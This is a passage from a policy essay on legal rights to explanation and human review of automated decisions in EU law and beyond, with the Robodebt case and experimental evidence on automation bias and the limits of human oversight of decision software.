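If a recruiter rejects someone after reading both their CV and a ranking, Article 86 would require the employer to explain how much the ranking mattered and why it chose others. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it further. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that the GDPR may limit the right's practical effect. The SCHUFA judgment strengthens that argument for credit, because it extended the GDPR to many decisions that humans had formally taken. Article 86 could matter more in recruitment and public benefits, where staff more often weigh a score against other information.

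*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, but Article 86 does not say so. The article also sets no deadline for the answer, whereas the GDPR gives organisations one month, or up to three for complex requests. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules.

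It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right under Article 86 yet. Austria's ministry of social affairs (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law did not postpone Article 86, but like the duty to report serious incidents, the article may have little effect until the rules on which systems are high-risk apply.

### A second look by a human

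Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The right to contest depends on the reviewer considering that point of view. For example, a bank employee who opens an applicant's file and confirms a refusal has intervened, but if the employee ignores the applicant's letter about a previous tenant's bill, the applicant has not been able to contest the decision. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the reviewer must consider any data the person adds.

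A person who contests a decision is not guaranteed a different one. The organisation must be able to show that it follows the GDPR, but it does not have to prove that refusing the loan was right. In practice the applicant has to produce the new fact and convince the reviewer. The organisation has one month, again extendable to three, to tell the applicant what it has done. The article does not suspend the decision during the review, so a buyer may lose the house if the lender takes the full three months.

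Article 22(3) applies only to solely automated decisions, so an applicant rejected by software can demand human review, but one rejected by an official after meaningful review cannot use it to demand a second review. This is reasonable if the first review was good. If it was careless, the applicant must first prove that it was not meaningful, using records that the organisation holds.

### Complaints and the dispute over remedies

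Someone who gets no useful answer can complain to an authority. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority must handle the complaint and report on progress within three months, and the person can go to court if it does not. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the breach does not affect them, but it guarantees them much less. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority only has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures.

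In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) present the criticism made by the digital rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe. They object that Article 85 gives complainants no procedural safeguards, does not require the authority to reply or investigate, and provides for no judicial scrutiny of the authority's actions. Some complainants may also have no authority to complain to, since the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states have not yet appointed all of their authorities.

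The EU legislature anticipated this criticism. The European Commission's *Recital 170* reproduces its answer, which is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whom AI systems harm. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier examine the main candidates and find gaps in each:

- **Data protection law** gives people strong rights against organisations and authorities, but several companies may have had a hand in an AI system, and it can be hard to tell which of them is responsible.
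- **Equality law** shifts the burden of proof to the organisation once a person has shown facts that suggest discrimination. An opaque system makes those first facts hard to find, and the person bears the cost and risk of suing.
- **Consumer law** lets associations sue on behalf of many people, including over breaches of the AI Act. Such cases are expensive, and associations struggle to fund them.
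- **Product liability law** lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only after a case has begun. People have to decide whether to sue before they have seen it.

The legislature's answer is most convincing for decisions by public bodies, because someone who loses a benefit can usually appeal under national law, and the court can examine the decision whatever part software played in it. It is much less convincing for a rejected job applicant, because a private employer generally does not have to offer applicants an appeal, and a ranking that is wrong but not discriminatory may not break equality law. Articles 85 and 86 may be the most useful rights such an applicant has, but neither leads to a review of the rejection.

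A court can award compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, but the claimant must prove that a breach of the regulation caused them damage. For a refused phone contract, the damage may amount to less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

### The stronger model for platform workers

People who work through platforms such as Uber or Deliveroo have better rights on paper. Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive applies to decisions that an automated system has taken or supported. A driver therefore does not have to prove that no human was meaningfully involved. The platform must provide:

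1. **Reasons.** A driver can ask for an explanation of any such decision. If the platform suspends an account, refuses payment or takes a similarly serious decision, it must give written reasons without being asked, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
2. **A human contact.** The driver can discuss the facts and reasons with a designated person who has the competence, training and authority for the task.
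3. **A review.** The driver, or a representative where national law allows it, can request one. The platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
4. **Correction.** If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

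The last two deadlines can conflict. If a platform suspends a driver's account on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 10 March, the platform must reply by 24 March. But the period for correcting the suspension seems to start with the original decision, so it would end on 15 March. A platform that replied on the last day would already have missed the deadline for correction. National laws could solve this by requiring correction within a fixed time after the request.

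Article 11 ("Human review") does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision. Since Article 10 already requires a human to make any decision to suspend an account, the same person could suspend an account and then review the suspension, and someone who has just approved a suspension is a poor judge of it.

A platform that refuses a review faces more serious consequences under the European Union directive than under the AI Act. The directive applies the GDPR's upper limit for fines to breaches of Article 11, lets courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, and protects workers who complain from reprisals. If a driver shows facts suggesting that a platform terminated their contract because they used these rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. Article 11 does not cover workers who also count as business users under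 a 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. Platforms may therefore argue that Article 11 does not cover some self-employed workers.

### Four countries out of 27

Most member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for turning the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted three that had passed the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not even published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's research. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

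A directive normally gives people no rights against a private company until national law implements it. If a platform blocks a Berlin driver's account, the driver therefore cannot rely on Article 11 against it and has only the GDPR and German law. The Commission can take a late member state to the CJEU, which can impose fines. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for implementing the EU's whistleblower directive late, as Human Rights Watch notes, but such fines do not compensate the workers who went without protection.

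Countries can be late in implementing the law on platform work without resisting it. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who was not surprised by delays in countries with recent or coming elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. Rainone was more worried that Czechia might use the new law to weaken protection for workers in other sectors.

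A country can also meet the deadline with a weaker law, and Estonia chose a minimal version. In July 2026, dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) quoted a ministry adviser on the draft, which required a human to take part in decisions such as blocking an account and let the worker demand a review only if no human had. Article 11 does not limit reviews to decisions made without a human, so if the final law kept that condition, Estonian drivers would lose the right to a review whenever a platform could point to a human who clicked "confirm". Estonia's economy minister had promised more, saying in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026) that platforms would bear the burden of proof when they blocked someone.

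### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty obliges states to make accessible and effective remedies available when AI systems violate human rights. Under Article 14, people must be able to complain to a competent authority and to get enough information to contest decisions that AI has taken or "substantially informed".

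Article 15 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. But the convention leaves the details to each state and sets no deadlines for giving reasons or replying. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets states choose how to address the risks from other private companies, so someone refused a loan by a private bank may gain little from it.

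The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, but a signature alone does not give anyone a right to a review, and a year later the treaty still lacked the required ratifications.

### Robodebt: disproving an average

Australia had several levels of review for welfare debts when it introduced the Robodebt scheme, but they did not stop the scheme from claiming money that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe.

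Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax data showed income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights. Take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then loses the job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights:

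- Apparent income in each fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- Apparent overpayment in each fortnight on benefit: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.50 = A$450
- Apparent debt: A$450 × 13 = **A$5,850**

The true debt is zero. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but many people on welfare move in and out of casual work.

The department wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not reply or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, it used the average. By law the department had to establish that a debt existed, but the scheme in effect made recipients disprove it. Early letters did not explain averaging and left out the helpline number. Some people learned of the debt only when a collector called.

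People who objected could ask the department to reassess the debt, then request a formal internal review, then appeal to a two-tier tribunal, and finally go to the Federal Court. An internal reviewer could replace the average with figures from payslips, which helped people who still had them. But a reviewer working under the department's own policy could not easily rule that an average could never prove a debt.

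The tribunal did so in March 2017, when Terry Carney, one of its members, decided that averaging did not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and it continued averaging. Hearings at the tribunal's first tier were private and it did not normally publish its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn that the argument had worked. An appeal would have taken the question to the second tier, which published its decisions.

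The courts also nearly missed the question of whether averaged income could by itself prove a debt. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. Masterton got the right result, but the scheme continued. The government did not concede that averaged income was insufficient proof until November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

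The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that officials later misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. The lawyers' warning would have been decisive in a review, but people seeking one had no way of knowing about it.

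The commission's 57 recommendations included a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The commission also wanted the tribunal to publish first-tier decisions that raise important points of law. This would let one successful objection help other people. The Platform Work Directive does something comparable by requiring a platform that corrects a decision to prevent similar decisions, a duty that Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not contain.

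When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. By then the government had begun to cancel debts based on averaging and refund what people had paid, even if they had never asked for a review.

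## What experiments show about human supervisors

Researchers have tested how well people supervise software by giving them advice from real or simulated systems and recording when they follow it. Their experiments concern three tendencies:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence speaks against it. It lowers the share of wrong outputs that supervisors catch.
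- **Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject a system's output even when following it would give better results. It raises the share of right outputs that supervisors reverse.
- **Selective adherence** is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. It leaves some groups with less protection than others.

### Twelve pairs of applicants

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

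In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and their results stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan worth €4.30, invested it in a project that tripled the money, and decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained AI systems on the results to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality, which lowered their measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. They were fair only in this sense, since using income could still put women at a disadvantage if they earned less.

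In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of them, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair system and 477 with a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic affected it. The researchers also told them which kind of system they had, and warned the generic group that relying on their system might lead them to discriminate.

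Despite this warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one, though they followed neither very much. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants differed by two, participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without.

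Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, reports that people were just as likely to follow either kind of AI but leaves out how rarely they followed either. A reader could easily think that the professionals had approved whatever the software suggested.

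Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Participants had rated gender the least important characteristic. Those without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 women each compete with an equally qualified man, and recruiters working alone choose the woman 52 times. If an AI always recommends the man, it has to change only five of these choices to reduce that number to 47. The recruiters still ignore it most of the time, but every choice it changes favours the man.

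According to Gaudeul and colleagues, participants also acted on their own preferences. They overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they liked, and followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the same kind. But these preferences influenced choices just as much without an AI as with either one. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that favours men, even if the AI does not strengthen that preference. The fair AI therefore did not neutralise participants' biases, and the generic AI added its own bias to theirs.

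### Wrong advice on medical scans

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from medicine, where experimenters usually know the correct answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

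| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion for every scan, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged them to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine but cautions against applying the percentages directly to clinical practice, partly because the system was simulated.

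Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI's false alarm.

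Automation bias can also occur with a system that greatly improves people's accuracy. In a randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan with and without AI, with a two-week break in between, and half started with the AI. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

The experiment produced 8,000 pairs of readings, each with one diagnosis the clinician made alone and one made with AI. In 833 pairs, a correct AI diagnosis led the clinician to correct a mistake. In 132, an incorrect AI diagnosis led the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. These 132 cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with AI.

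That percentage makes the clinicians look more gullible than they were. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and in 7% it was wrong where the clinician had been right without it. Clinicians kept their correct answer in about three quarters of those cases and switched to the wrong one in the rest. Yet all the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. An organisation therefore cannot find out by asking its supervisors whether they have automation bias.

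### Advice that fits a stereotype

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands which of three teachers should not have their contract renewed. Participants saw a performance score for each teacher and a written evaluation by a member of the personnel staff. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to follow the score or the evaluation. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others were told that human experts had.

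| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert, and did not find this in any of the three groups. This is a narrower test than whether people follow software against other evidence, which about one citizen in nine did. Those citizens may not have been wrong, because the instructions described the score as 95% accurate. For the same reason, the large majority who set the score aside may have been too sceptical, though of scores in general and not of algorithms in particular.

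To test for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against the teacher when the name was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. The difference is significant on a one-sided test, which they had planned because they expected a higher rate for the Moroccan name, but not on the stricter two-sided test (*p* = 0.083).

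Most of the difference came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. Among them, the shares were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. The experiment was too small to establish that these two gaps differ, and it provides only weak evidence that people follow software selectively.

The civil servants followed the score less often against the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than against the one with the Dutch name (8.3%), the opposite of what the theory predicts. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and many mentioned the scandal in their answers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it is the most plausible explanation. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear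 unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government.

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people revise an algorithm's scores for job applicants. When asked about bias, about 60% of those given a biased algorithm had not noticed it, and people with a more negative attitude towards the disadvantaged group were more likely to miss it. Even so, participants changed the biased algorithm's scores more than the unbiased one's. They apparently saw that some scores were wrong without recognising that the errors consistently hurt one group, so they might not have reported discrimination even if a manager had asked about it.

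### How one supervisor can show all three tendencies

These results are consistent if supervisors' trust in software varies from one decision to the next. For example, a recruiter using a tool that ranks applicants might ignore its interview grades, believing that people are better judges of character (algorithm aversion). The same recruiter might accept its low rating of a foreign degree because checking it would take an hour (automation bias), and accept its low score for an applicant with a foreign name because they expected a low score (selective adherence).

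The experiments differed in ways that would produce such mixed results. The radiologists had to interpret difficult images and had just seen the system give ten correct answers in a row. Participants in the Dutch experiments had a written evaluation that clearly contradicted the score. The hiring and banking professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did, had their own opinions about them, and never learned whether a choice had been right. In interviews, some of them doubted that an AI could rate a job interview at all.

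An overall rate of agreement hides the difference between accepting correct and incorrect advice, so it is more useful to compare how often supervisors defer when the system is right and when it is wrong. The clinicians reading knee scans adopted the AI's answer 97% of the time when their own unaided answer had been wrong and the AI was right, and 24% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. A supervisor who deferred 60% of the time in both cases would show no ability to tell the system's correct answers from its errors.

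### When a human and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many supervisors do.

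One meta-analysis found that humans with AI did better than humans alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine tests that used different scales. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiments | Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
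|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significant) |

Whether people and an AI did better together depended most on which was better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people and an AI tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

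Organisations often introduce software where they expect it to be more accurate than their staff. In experiments where the AI was more accurate than people, giving a human the final say made results worse, on average, than leaving the decision to the AI. Defenders of oversight in these cases therefore need a reason other than better average accuracy, such as protecting rights that an accurate decision can still violate.

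The knee-scan experiment is an exception to the average. Its figures imply that the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the average clinician. Together they were right 96.4% of the time. The AI and the clinicians tended to make mistakes on different scans, and the clinicians usually deferred to the AI when they should have.

The findings may also change as the technology does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger analysis of newer systems published on 26 October 2026, found a loss again. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, such as chatbots that write text. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Humans with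 AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, humans with AI did worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

The agents may have missed studies or copied figures wrongly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The newer analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which usually appears long after the experiment, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the earlier findings suggest that human-AI combinations will perform worse than AI alone more often.

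Neither average is a good guide to how a case handler would review a benefit decision drafted by a language model. The search for the newer analysis started partly from reviews of education, programming, creative work, medicine and office productivity, and its results combine measures of speed, accuracy and quality. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a language model's fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, and so makes automation bias more likely. None of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

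In the newer analysis, combinations of humans and AI did better when each handled separate parts of the task than when both worked on the whole task. This may help in deciding how to organise the work, but it is only an association, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Such a division of labour succeeded on a large scale in Sweden, in a trial of 105,915 women. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the standard procedure. In the other, AI sorted the scans by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist read the scans with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk. The AI also supported the radiologists as they read.

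*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). For every 1,000 women with cancer, radiologists using AI found the disease at screening in 67 more. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, so the improvement did not come from flagging more healthy women. Radiologists using AI also had 44% fewer scans to read.

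The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it did not measure how much the radiologists contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that did include such a group. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (margin of error 0.93 to 1.04), while one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many. The radiologist's contribution to detection may therefore have been modest.

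The trial also did not separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of advising the radiologists. If most of the improvement came from sorting, a benefits office that only shows its staff a risk score should not expect similar results.

### Explanations and confidence scores

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well humans and AI did together. This is disappointing because explanations are the most obvious remedy for automation bias. A supervisor who knows why the software reached a result should find it easier to spot a bad reason. In the newer analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but again this is only an association.

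A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by more than four percentage points with an unbiased system that gave explanations, and fell by more than 11 points, to 61.7%, with a biased system that gave none. When the biased system also gave explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant according to AuntMinnieEurope's version of the report. The clinicians could not use the explanations to recognise bad advice.

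Some explanations may make bad advice more convincing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study that compared local explanations, which highlight the relevant part of an image, with global ones, which explain more generally how the system reaches its results. When the AI was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

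Taken at face value, local explanations gain 7.5 points when the AI is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong. They raise average accuracy with any system that is right more than a quarter of the time:

2.5 ÷ (7.5 + 2.5) = 25%

A hospital that cares about average accuracy should therefore choose local explanations. But a supervisor's task is to catch wrong outputs, and local explanations were no better for that and possibly worse. Someone who tests an explanation only by its effect on average accuracy could easily choose one that weakens oversight.

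In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every participant with AI support saw how much weight the system gave each characteristic. For the generic system, the screen showed that men received a better grade than women for their gender. Participants' choices still shifted against women, even though this explanation made the discrimination about as clear as it could be. The experiment had no group that used AI without explanations, so the shift might have been larger without them.

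### Deciding first, training and accountability

Another remedy is to have supervisors record their own answer before they see the software's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants assessed X-ray images, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Hua and colleagues used the same sequence in their face-matching experiment and found a similar pattern. Deciding first therefore does not stop people from being misled. Finding out whether it reduces the problem would require a comparison with people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

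Software could also withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. In the knee-scan experiment, the AI did more harm than good when its result fell within a certain range between a clear "yes" and a clear "no". The researchers estimated that hiding its diagnosis in such cases would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They assumed that each clinician would then give the same answer as in the round without AI, but did not test this. In another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding predictions helped when the human was better than the AI, but that showing them all was preferable when the AI was better. A benefits office would therefore need to know how good its staff are without the software before deciding what to hide from them.

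The researchers also gave those clinicians some training before they began, explaining how accurate the AI was, showing them examples of its mistakes and telling them not to rely on it completely. The clinicians still gave up a quarter of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. An untrained group might have given up more, but the study did not include one. Experienced radiologists did better, but they had spent years learning to read scans, so their results are not evidence that short courses on AI work.

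Training might work by getting people to check more. *Check the box!* found, in an experiment on the preselection of job applicants, that how thoroughly people verified the software's output affected the quality of their decisions. It offers only initial evidence on how to encourage thorough checking, and concludes that both the organisation of the work and the design of the software matter.

Many other proposals have less evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined existing reviews and found that they mostly recommended remedies such as education without assessing their effect. It notes that individual experiments have tested some remedies, such as cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think about a case before they accept an output.

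Holding supervisors accountable could make them more careful, but the effect depends largely on what they are accountable for. After the benefits scandal, the Dutch civil servants gave less weight to an algorithm's score than to an expert's. Because the score in the experiment always conflicted with the written evaluation, we cannot tell whether they had become better at recognising bad scores or trusted algorithms less. The Polish counsellors were accountable only for disagreeing with the software, so agreeing was safer.

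Supervisors may also feel more accountable to their employer than to the people they are supposed to protect. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the participants joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. A bank that wrote such guidance could make its supervisors' decisions considerably better or worse.

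### From paid tasks to real offices

The Joint Research Centre's participants were closer to real supervisors than those in many experiments. They worked in hiring or banking, and 55% of them often used decision-support software in their jobs. But they earned an average of only €6.00 for hiring decisions and €4.40 for lending decisions, and they chose between strangers using six characteristics, whereas a recruiter can also read a whole CV, telephone a former employer or ask a colleague. Those interviewed found the set-up relevant to their work, but objected to the choice of characteristics and the form of the AI's recommendations.

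Other differences between experiments and real use could affect the results in either direction. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Errors in a working system are usually rarer, which makes supervisors less vigilant, so they may catch a smaller share than the radiologists did. But a radiologist whose patient could die of a missed cancer may look harder than one taking part in a test. Online workers may be a poor substitute for radiologists in either setting, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in their newer analysis that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants.

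An hour-long experiment also leaves out much of what shapes a supervisor's behaviour, such as a backlog, a manager who asks why someone changed a result, and months of routine in which the software is nearly always right. In real offices, these conditions can produce very different results. Polish counsellors hardly ever changed a profile, while staff who screen air passengers in the EU rejected most matches. An employer therefore cannot use the 55% from the hiring experiment or the 24% from the knee scans to predict how its own staff will behave.

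Participants in the hiring experiment complained about the lack of feedback, but that part of the experiment is more realistic. A radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether a suspicion was correct. A recruiter may find out that hiring someone was a mistake, but almost never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. The Joint Research Centre could score every choice because all 528 applicants had already completed the arithmetic task. An employer would have to hire some of the people its software and recruiters had both rejected to get the same information.

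## Safeguards that do not depend on an individual supervisor

Lawmakers can try to make supervisors better at the job or rely on them less, since supervisors often follow wrong outputs and reject right ones. In the influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on how public bodies use software and argued for relying on supervisors less.

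### Green's argument against oversight policies

Some of these policies restrict decisions made by software alone, others stress that staff may depart from the software's output, and the most demanding require meaningful human involvement. According to Green, they all assume that people can recognise a wrong output and will correct it, but experiments do not support this assumption. Agencies tend to buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this irony in industrial automation in 1983.

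Green thinks that requiring human oversight is harmful as well as useless, because it makes flawed software look acceptable. An agency that could not otherwise defend a biased score may get away with using it by promising that a human will decide. The ruling in *State v. Loomis* fits this pattern, since it limited how judges may use a risk score but let them keep using it.

Oversight policies also affect who gets blamed when a wrong output harms someone. The supervisor who approved the output is easier to identify than the manager who bought the software or the company that sold it. Green therefore expects these policies to protect agencies and vendors by leaving the blame with the staff who approved the outputs, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

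The claim about people's abilities has the strongest evidence, although it describes the average supervisor, and some do much better. It is harder to test whether oversight makes bad software acceptable, because we rarely know what an agency would have done without being able to promise human oversight. The claim about blame describes office politics better than EU law, which mainly holds the organisation responsible.

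### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give that name to the use of reassuring language about human involvement. Like greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is, humanwashing makes a product look as good as possible and leaves out its drawbacks.

The main criticism concerns the phrase "human in the loop", which comes from control engineering. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the robot, and an operator who can change those instructions is in the loop. A benefit decision has no such return path, because the refusal does not go back to the employer or tax office that supplied the data. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that its staff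 have control when they only receive a copy of the result.

Wilson and colleagues propose asking two questions about any such claim. The first is whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, the second is what effect they have and what evidence there is for it. People who label examples for a model may be in a learning loop, but they do not oversee its later decisions about claimants.

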